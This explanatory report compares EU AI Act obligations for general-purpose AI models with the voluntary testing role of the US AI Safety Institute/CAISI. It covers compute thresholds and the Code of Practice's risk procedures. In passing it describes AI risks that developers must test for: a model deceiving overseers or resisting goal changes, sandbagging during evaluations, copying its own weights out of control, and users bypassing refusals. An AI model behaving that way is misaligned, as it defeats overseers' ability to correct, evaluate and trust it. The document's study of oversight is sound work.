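# Oversight of frontier AI in the European Union and the United States: the EU AI Act and the US AI Safety Institute

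## What are the two approaches, and where did they come from?

The European Union oversees the most capable AI models through a law, the AI Act, which places legal duties on companies that develop AI or use it in their work. The US federal government has no comparable law and relies mainly on a small office in the Department of Commerce that tests models when their developers agree to it. The office began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

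The AI Act is a statute, so it binds companies whether or not they consent, while CAISI relies on agreements, which bind only those who sign them, and only to what they signed. The Act resembles a food hygiene inspector, who can close a restaurant after finding rats. CAISI is closer to a consultant invited in by the owner, although it is part of the government and has a national security focus. Such a consultant may well learn more than the inspector, because the owner has less reason to hide things, but the owner decides which rooms to open and whether to act on the advice.

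The American choice is deliberate. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), attributes US leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". When the White House presented a further order and a voluntary accord with AI companies that September, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The institute's duties also include helping to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page names no foreign law, but the AI Act is an obvious candidate.

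### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The strongest model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT is one, but the model that powered the same chatbot two years earlier no longer is, because newer models are more capable.

The AI Act uses a broader term, the *general-purpose AI (GPAI) model*, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The same model might help a pupil with an essay and answer a phone company's customers. The term covers general-purpose frontier models and many far less capable ones. The Act has a narrower category for the most capable, the GPAI model with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

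Those operations are the model's *training compute*, which is the number of arithmetic steps (mostly multiplications and additions) that computers carried out to train it. The threshold is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum per second, they would need about 40 million years to get there. Lawmakers use compute for much the same reason that some tax authorities use engine size. The maker can calculate it before anyone drives the car, although it only roughly tracks what the authorities care about. The Act allows for this roughness with a separate annex of criteria for designating models with systemic risk, which is listed in the summary by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency.

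A model becomes an AI system when someone adds an interface, instructions and other software to make a product. A *high-risk AI system* is one that serves a purpose, or is part of a product, that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a recipe assistant running on the same model is not, because the category depends on how the system is used rather than how powerful the technology is.

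The Act assigns duties by role. The firm that develops the hiring software and sells it under its own name is the *provider*, and a supermarket chain that uses it to choose cashiers is the *deployer*. Under *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a firm that has a system or model developed for it and then markets it is also a provider. The company that trained the underlying GPAI model is the provider of that model. One rejected application can therefore involve three companies with different duties. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a birthday speech has none of these roles, because private use does not make a person a deployer.

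A *pre-deployment evaluation* is a test of a model's capabilities or safeguards before its public release. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026), compared such tests to car crash tests to show how far AI lags behind cars. The US road safety agency drives cars with dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, but no federal agency does the equivalent for AI models. AI is also harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the news agency that when an AI agent books a flight, a tester who checks only whether the booking is correct can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

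### How the AI Act grew out of product-safety law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. According to *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, in the legal journal eucrim, the proposal kept the two aims of the Commission's 2020 white paper, which were to encourage the use of AI and to deal with its risks. The Commission's press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), called the plan the world's first legal framework on AI and presented it together with new safety rules for machinery.

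The pairing with machinery reflects the Commission's decision to regulate AI systems by the method the EU has long used for goods such as toys, lifts and machines. Under this method, the law states what a safe product must achieve, the manufacturer checks the product against those requirements and documents the result, and public authorities can later inspect it and take it off the market. For some dangerous products, an outside body must also check. The full title of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) still shows the connection, because it lists earlier laws that the Act amends, including laws on tractors, cars, ships' equipment and railways.

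Product law also explains why Article 1 of the Act mentions the internal market before safety. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the amended text, which begins with improving the EU's internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, and then turns to protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The idea is that a single set of rules lets a company sell the same product in every member state, and that buyers will trust it.

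This method starts from what a product is for, so the 2021 draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put heavy obligations on high-risk ones, required some other systems, such as chatbots, to disclose that they are AI, and left the rest largely alone. The draft had no rules for models that can do almost anything, which have no single use to sort by.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before the European Parliament and the national governments had agreed on the law. As generative AI spread, they added a chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It requires developers to document all such models, and to assess the risks of the most advanced ones and keep them secure, whatever anyone later builds with them. The finished Act therefore still regulates AI by what people use it for, but it also regulates models by what they can do. Most of what the EU requires of frontier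 developers comes from the GPAI chapter, which the Commission had not planned.

Parliament adopted its position on 13 March 2024 and the Council, which represents the national governments, took its decision on 21 May, according to the Act's preamble (European Union, 2024). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, without first being written into national law. Its requirements were originally due to apply in steps from February 2025 to August 2027, with the GPAI duties starting in August 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments dated 8 July 2026, has since delayed the rules for high-risk systems.

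### How the American institute began, and why it keeps changing its name

The US institute grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and the next president can cancel it. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency best known for measurement and technical standards, to write guidelines for testing AI. In a step closer to European law, it also used the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War, to require developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training and safety tests.

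The British and American governments announced AI safety institutes within days of each other at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. The American institute was placed in NIST. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* gives its first budget as $10 million and lists Elizabeth Kelly as its director from February 2024. The Associated Press still put the annual allocation at $10 million in November 2026, about an eighth of what the British institute receives, so funding has not kept pace with the industry's growth. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link such institutes in a network, and the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists the EU among the members. The EU also tests models, but it does so under a statute.

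President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". However, the institute's guidance had always been voluntary and could not legally limit anyone. FedScoop, in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, judged that the institute had dropped the word "safety" but kept more or less the same main job of evaluating models, serving as industry's contact point in government and making voluntary agreements with developers. Britain made a similar change in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security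 Institute.

The second renaming had a different cause. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", including on their websites. NIST's site now calls the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order does not mention the institute, so the link is an inference, but the timing leaves little doubt. NIST last edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after the signing. By 12 October a CNA report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, was using the name CAISSI. The institute's name most likely changed in the two weeks after the order.

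The order's stated reason for changing the term is that the old one no longer captures what the technology can do. The Hindustan Times, which printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, saw the change as an attempt to improve AI's public image and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which is broad enough that the new term covers email spam filters in federal documents.

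Agencies do not have to correct historical documents, and the name CAISI still appears in older items in the news list on NIST's site. It remains the more convenient name because the institute published most of its evaluations under it.

The US arrangement has also been easier to change than the EU's. The EU had to pass another regulation through Parliament and Council to postpone some of the AI Act's deadlines. In the United States, a president cancelled the founding order in a day and a cabinet secretary recast the institute by announcement. The US arrangement can adapt quickly to a fast-moving technology, but developers and the public have little assurance that it will look the same a year later.

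### The two arrangements side by side

| | EU: AI Act | US: CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Regulation, binding in all member states | Office in a non-regulatory agency, working through voluntary agreements |
| Who is covered | Providers of GPAI models; providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Developers that sign an agreement |
| Who tests | The provider; for GPAI models, the Commission's AI Office can also run its own evaluations | CAISI, often with other federal agencies |
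| What sanction exists | Fines, and restriction or withdrawal from the EU market | None; a developer can decline to take part |

CAISI's reach is somewhat wider than the second row suggests. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the models. CAISI can test these models without permission, and in 2026 it assessed two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It depends on developers' consent for closed models, which include the strongest American ones, and especially for access before release.

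## What must the developer of a general-purpose model do under EU law?

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act set out the duties, which have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information about it to the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers. A Californian company that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a French one, and must first appoint a representative in the EU.

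### Which models count as general-purpose

Under the Act, a GPAI model must show "significant generality", but that phrase doesn't make clear to developers which models qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose that number because developers use roughly that many operations to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and one of the Act's recitals treats models of that size as general.

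The Commission allows for exceptions to the rule in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules even if it passes 10^23, because it does one job. A smaller model would be covered if it turned out to be good at many things. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will enforce the Act on this basis, so a developer who reads it differently is taking a risk.

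The duties normally apply once a provider first supplies the model in the EU, whether as a download, through a chatbot or as a paid service for programmers. The European Commission also counts some internal use as supply, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Research before release does not count, so a lab that kept its strongest model for its own research could argue that the duties do not apply to that model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI while it runs, treats the Act's exemptions for internal deployment as a weakness.

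### The four duties of every provider

The first duty listed on the European Commission's *Article 53* page is to prepare technical documentation for regulators. It covers how the provider trained and tested the model and what the tests found. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The provider does not have to publish any of this, but must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.

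The provider must also give separate information to companies that build on the model. This information must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The maker of hiring software, for instance, can hardly assess its product for bias if it knows nothing about the underlying model. Annex XII lists the minimum information required, including details such as the maximum input size. The provider can still protect its trade secrets.

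The copyright policy mainly concerns opt-outs. EU law generally lets companies copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved that right. A newspaper, for example, can reserve this right with a machine-readable notice on its website. The provider has to find and respect these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary.

Only the summary of training content is for the general public. It must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office. Because it is a summary, a novelist may not be able to tell from it whether a particular book was in the training data.

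### What open-source developers can skip

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. If it is outside the EU, it does not need a representative there. The rationale for these exemptions is that an open model is already transparent. The copyright policy and the public summary are still compulsory because, as the European Commission points out, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or compliance with copyright law.

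The Commission reads "open-source" strictly. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, change and pass on the model, and its weights, architecture and instructions for use must be public. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. The provider must not charge for the model, even indirectly by offering it only on a website that carries paid advertisements or by collecting users' personal data for anything other than security. The provider may sell optional support and place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Some models that their developers market as open would not meet these conditions.

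The exemption disappears altogether if the model poses systemic risk.

### How a model comes to be classed as a systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable GPAI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that rely on the model. For example, a security flaw could be systemic if it is in a model behind thousands of chatbots, but not if it is only in one shop's chatbot.

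A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The standard rises as the technology advances, so a model can stop meeting it without changing. Because capabilities are difficult to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it used more than 10^25 operations in training.

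According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate their compute before the main training run starts. The Commission can therefore receive a notification before the model exists. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider arrived at it.

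The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof, and the Commission wants evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The provider cannot rely on safeguards, because a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses a risk that must be managed. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

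Lawyers disagree about whether high-impact capabilities alone are enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act as also requiring that the model pose a systemic risk, as defined there. The Commission's guidelines treat the capabilities as enough unless the provider shows that the model poses no such risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of all models with systemic risk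 and keep it current, without revealing trade secrets.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes designating ESM3, a model for designing proteins whose training took 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose, and its own rule of thumb is based on whether a model generates language, images or video.

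### Calculating the compute

The Commission lets providers choose their method, provided that the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For most language models, the simplest one is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains where the 6 comes from. For every token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The computer then calculates how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more.

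| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |

The smaller model would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The larger model's figures are those of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. For this model, a more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula is off by about 6%. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

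A provider can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the training time. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a top speed of close to 10^15 operations per second. If they ran at 40% of that speed, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take a little over two months. Having two methods helps a regulator because a provider that understated its compute would have to make both sets of figures agree.

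Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating the total. The European Commission includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, from the main training run to later fine-tuning. If a company generates 100 training examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count. In distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, the teacher's training does not count either. The smaller model can therefore gain some of the teacher's ability without most of the teacher's compute.

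### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, adds four duties:

- **Evaluate the model** with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- **Assess and mitigate systemic risks** at EU level, including risks that arise during development.
- **Track and report serious incidents** to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
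- **Protect the model and its physical infrastructure** with adequate cybersecurity.

The European Commission counts a serious security breach as an incident, including when the model copies its own parameters outside the provider's control. It also treats the main training run as the start of the model's lifecycle, so the duty to manage risks begins long before release and lasts as long as the model is in use.

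The article is the law's central safety provision, but it is short and does not name any tests or define how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice fills in those details, and the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. A provider that does not follow the code must show that it complies with the article in some other way. *Beyond Training* cites a critic, Carey, who objects that this approach leaves private companies to define critical risks.

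### Modified models and older models

A bank that fine-tunes someone else's model on its own documents will rarely become the provider of a new one. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, that would be 2.1 × 10^24 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, says that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute of the main training run. The Commission expects few companies to exceed the threshold for now.

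If the company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. Someone modifying Llama 3.1 405B could use up to about 1.3 × 10^25 operations before the law applied to them, but if Meta had kept its figures secret, the limit would be only 3.3 × 10^24.

A company that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on all four extra duties. The one-third rule is only indicative, which is useful because a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

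Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain these models where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any gaps in compliance. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An old model therefore seems to keep its later deadline even after substantial updates, which gives providers a reason to improve an existing model instead of building a new one.

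### Is compute a good test?

Heim and Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. A company knows its planned compute in advance, whereas a regulator can't use capability tests until the model exists, or user numbers until it is in use. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be confident of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. Compute is also hard to dispute because outsiders can check it against chips and running time without seeing the model. Because compute is expensive, the threshold spares most small companies.

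The threshold's weakness is that compute is only a proxy for capability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly capable models. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the lower end, the 70-billion-parameter model would perform as if it had used about 3 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold, but its official total would rise by only 1% if the extra training used the usual amount of compute.

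Many recent models also improve their answers by computing for longer after the user asks a question. *Beyond Training* compared the EU threshold with the higher one in President Biden's revoked executive order and found that neither attached any duty to this kind of compute. Spending more on it can therefore make the same model considerably more capable without changing its official compute total.

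The threshold can cover too many models as well as too few. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. Erben and colleagues later forecast how many models would have passed 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to be a useful guide to the true number, but even a few hundred models would be a lot of work for the AI Office.

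Heim and Koessler accept most of these limits. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, then use closer tests to decide what a developer must do. They think the Act mostly works this way, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. This seems a little generous, because all four extra duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, and contesting the classification does not suspend them.

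Designation is also a slow way to regulate a capable model trained with little compute. The Commission first has to notice the model, and the duties begin only when it informs the provider. In theory, the Act covers any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, but under the Commission's guidelines only the compute threshold and the one-third rule trigger notification until the Commission adopts further criteria. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicted that the compute threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff in the law, and that prediction looks right so far.

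### Proposals to change or replace the threshold

Lawmakers expected to revise the 10^25 threshold. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls it an initial threshold and says benchmarks should supplement it. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, and can do so without a new law. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, still gives that figure.

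Erben and colleagues recommend raising the compute threshold to 10^26, with reviews twice a year, so that the AI Office can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Heim is a co-author of this study too, so it is not an independent endorsement of compute as a measure. They found that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold would delay the same problem by about a year and a half. It would also remove Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption and make it easier to miss a frontier model trained with less compute. They acknowledge that efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, while the AI Office's limited capacity is a reason to raise it.

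Their study was one of six by outside experts that the European Commission (2025) released through the JRC that October. The studies present the experts' opinions, not Commission policy. Several propose measuring something other than compute. One, summarised in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, would combine scores from tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into a single measure of capability. The authority would set the cutoff by reference to an existing model, and experts would update the method every six months. This measure is closer to what the law is meant to address, but nobody can test a model before training it. Developers would also have an incentive to make their models score badly, because a high score would bring extra obligations.

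*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes adding tests for specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The rules would then apply only to models that are both capable and potentially harmful. This would address the complaint that capability is not the same as risk, but such tests are still in development, according to the paper.

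Another study proposes measuring systemic risk by how many people use a model. As CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains, a model can affect society on a large scale simply because so many people rely on it. A mediocre model with 100 million users might spread more misinformation than a highly capable one with a thousand. User numbers become available even later than test results, so they could not give the early warning that compute does. But they are already among the criteria in Annex XIII, so the Commission could use them to designate a popular model as posing systemic risk now, without waiting for the threshold to be amended.

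## How does the Code of Practice turn legal duties into safety procedures?

For models with systemic risk, the Code of Practice supplies the detailed procedure that Article 55 lacks. The provider writes down in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against those limits, adds safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable, and explains the result to the AI Office. Critics have objected to letting the provider choose its own limits.

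### How experts drafted the Code, and what a signatory gains

Drafting of the code began in October 2024, according to *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The law firm Freshfields (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text followed on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Nine independent experts wrote the safety chapter and held more than ten workshops with model developers, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk posted by the research group FAR.AI.

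The number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 16 in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final version. The draft also dropped numerical performance indicators and said not to expect them in the final version. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures in the finished Code, which has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all GPAI providers and are fairly simple. The transparency chapter, for instance, includes a form for the technical documentation. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

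Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they used another method. Under the Code's own objectives, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the law. Henry Papadatos, who commented on the drafts, therefore overstates the benefit when he calls it a "presumption of conformity" in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

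Lighter supervision may matter more in practice. The Commission has promised signatories more trust (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in more detail.

### The provider writes its own rulebook

Suppose a developer notifies the Commission on 1 March that its next model will pass 10^25 operations, and plans to release it on 1 September. Under the Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), the developer must approve a Safety and Security Framework by four weeks after the notification or two weeks before the release, whichever is earlier. In this case, the deadline is 29 March. The developer must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

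The framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, rather than the results for one model. It sets out the company's risk levels, the safeguards it would need at each level, and when during development it will run quick tests. It also includes the company's forecasts of when a model will reach the next level, so the AI Office can get some warning of a dangerous capability before anyone has built it.

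The company must review the framework at least every 12 months and record any cases in which it broke its own rules. It must also decide who is responsible for what. It can meet this requirement, for example, by having a board committee oversee risk management and assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Otherwise the same person might have to weigh the risks against a launch date. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division of responsibilities as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification, and gives companies a checklist.

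Developers can also copy from a template by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code.

### Which risks the provider must examine

Every signatory has to examine four risks, whatever it thinks of their relevance to its model:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.* The model could make it much easier to build or use such weapons, or make an attack or accident much worse.
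- *Loss of control.* People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for instance because it deceives them or resists changes to its goals.
- *Cyber offence.* The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- *Harmful manipulation.* The model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

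The company must also look for other systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues list examples to consider, including major accidents, threats to privacy, harm to mental health, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power. The company has more freedom with these risks, because it can conclude that a risk is not specific to the most advanced models or would not spread widely enough to count as systemic.

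For each risk, the developer works out scenarios. For a biological risk, it might list the steps a person with some laboratory training would take, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, and identify where a chatbot's advice would help. The developer then gathers evidence from tests of the model and from outside sources, such as research papers and records of past incidents. Finally, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

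The estimate can be a percentage range with a sum in euros, or a word such as "moderate". The AI Office may therefore receive a probability from one company and only a word from another, which would make their models hard to compare.

### How much risk is acceptable

The developer has to define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four compulsory risks. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A simple scale for biological risk might have three tiers: a model that offers no more help than a search engine, one that helps trained biologists work faster, and one that could guide a beginner through the whole process. The developer might decide to release a middle-tier model only with strong safeguards, and not to release a top-tier model.

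The decision must include a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something, the model may improve after testing, or users may get around the safeguards. Similarly, manufacturers build a lift rated for eight people to hold more.

If the risk is acceptable, the developer can continue developing the model or release it. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

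Some companies want an exception that applies when a competitor has already released a dangerous model. The argument for such a "marginal-risk" clause is that one more dangerous model adds little to the existing risk. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told signatories on 17 July 2026 to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that the AI Office expects strict evidence and procedures. This caution seems justified, because if every developer used such a clause freely, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

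### What a model evaluation must include

The developer must evaluate the model for each systemic risk before release, using methods that are at least state of the art. These can include sets of questions, practical tasks, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, since a fixed test finds only the problems its designers thought of.

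Samwald and colleagues set three standards of rigour:

- *Internal validity* means that the result is accurate for the test itself. If the answers were in the training data, for example, a high score might only show that the model had memorised them.
- *External validity* means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- *Reproducibility* means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

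Testers must also try hard to bring out everything the model can do, which researchers call *elicitation*. They must be at least as skilled as the people who might realistically misuse the model, and give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. If a hacker could connect the model to a web browser and let it try a hundred times, a test with one attempt and no browser would understate the danger. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, where a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does badly.

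Developers also have to test their safeguards. A developer that relies on the model's refusals to keep biological risk acceptable, for example, has to check whether users can get around them with clever prompts or remove them by fine-tuning.

The Code is fairly specific about what the testing team needs:

| Resource | What the Code calls for |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Technical skill and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field |
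| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | Relevant details such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), training data and earlier results |
| Time | Enough to do the work properly; at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases |
| Support | Enough computing power, staff and engineering help to repeat tests and fix bugs |

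Access to a version with few safeguards matters because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. If the public version refuses to discuss a dangerous virus, the tester learns that the refusal works but cannot tell what information the model could give without that safeguard.

### When outsiders must test the model

The developer must test the model internally, and qualified external evaluators must also assess it with the same access, time and resources as the developer's teams. The evaluators must be financially independent of the developer and free from its control when reaching their conclusions. They also need expertise in the risk being assessed and adequate information security.

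Under the first of two exceptions, the developer can skip external evaluation for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and must present no materially different danger. The developer has to know the reference model well, so it will usually choose one of its own. This exception might cover a smaller, cheaper version of last year's model, but would not cover a new model that clearly outperforms all earlier ones.

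Any model that was on the market before the Code was published can be a reference model without having gone through the procedure, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This is a weakness because a developer could justify skipping outside tests by comparing its model with one that outsiders never tested.

The other exception applies if the developer searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. With another 20 business days for testing, the developer in the example would have to start looking by early July to release its model on 1 September, or earlier if it wanted time to fix any problems. If the search fails, the developer can still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

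This resembles a proposal by the think tank interface, which wanted outside assessment by default and an exemption only after a four-week search for an evaluator had failed. The exception could matter a good deal because, according to Christoph, few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

Outside scrutiny continues after release. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The developer must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and normally cannot make them wait more than 30 business days to publish their findings.

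### Safeguards and security

The developer can choose its safeguards. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, or give only vetted users access at first. The safeguards have to suit how it releases the model. For example, a company can block a suspicious user if it runs a chatbot on its own servers, but not if that user has already downloaded published weights, which the company cannot take back.

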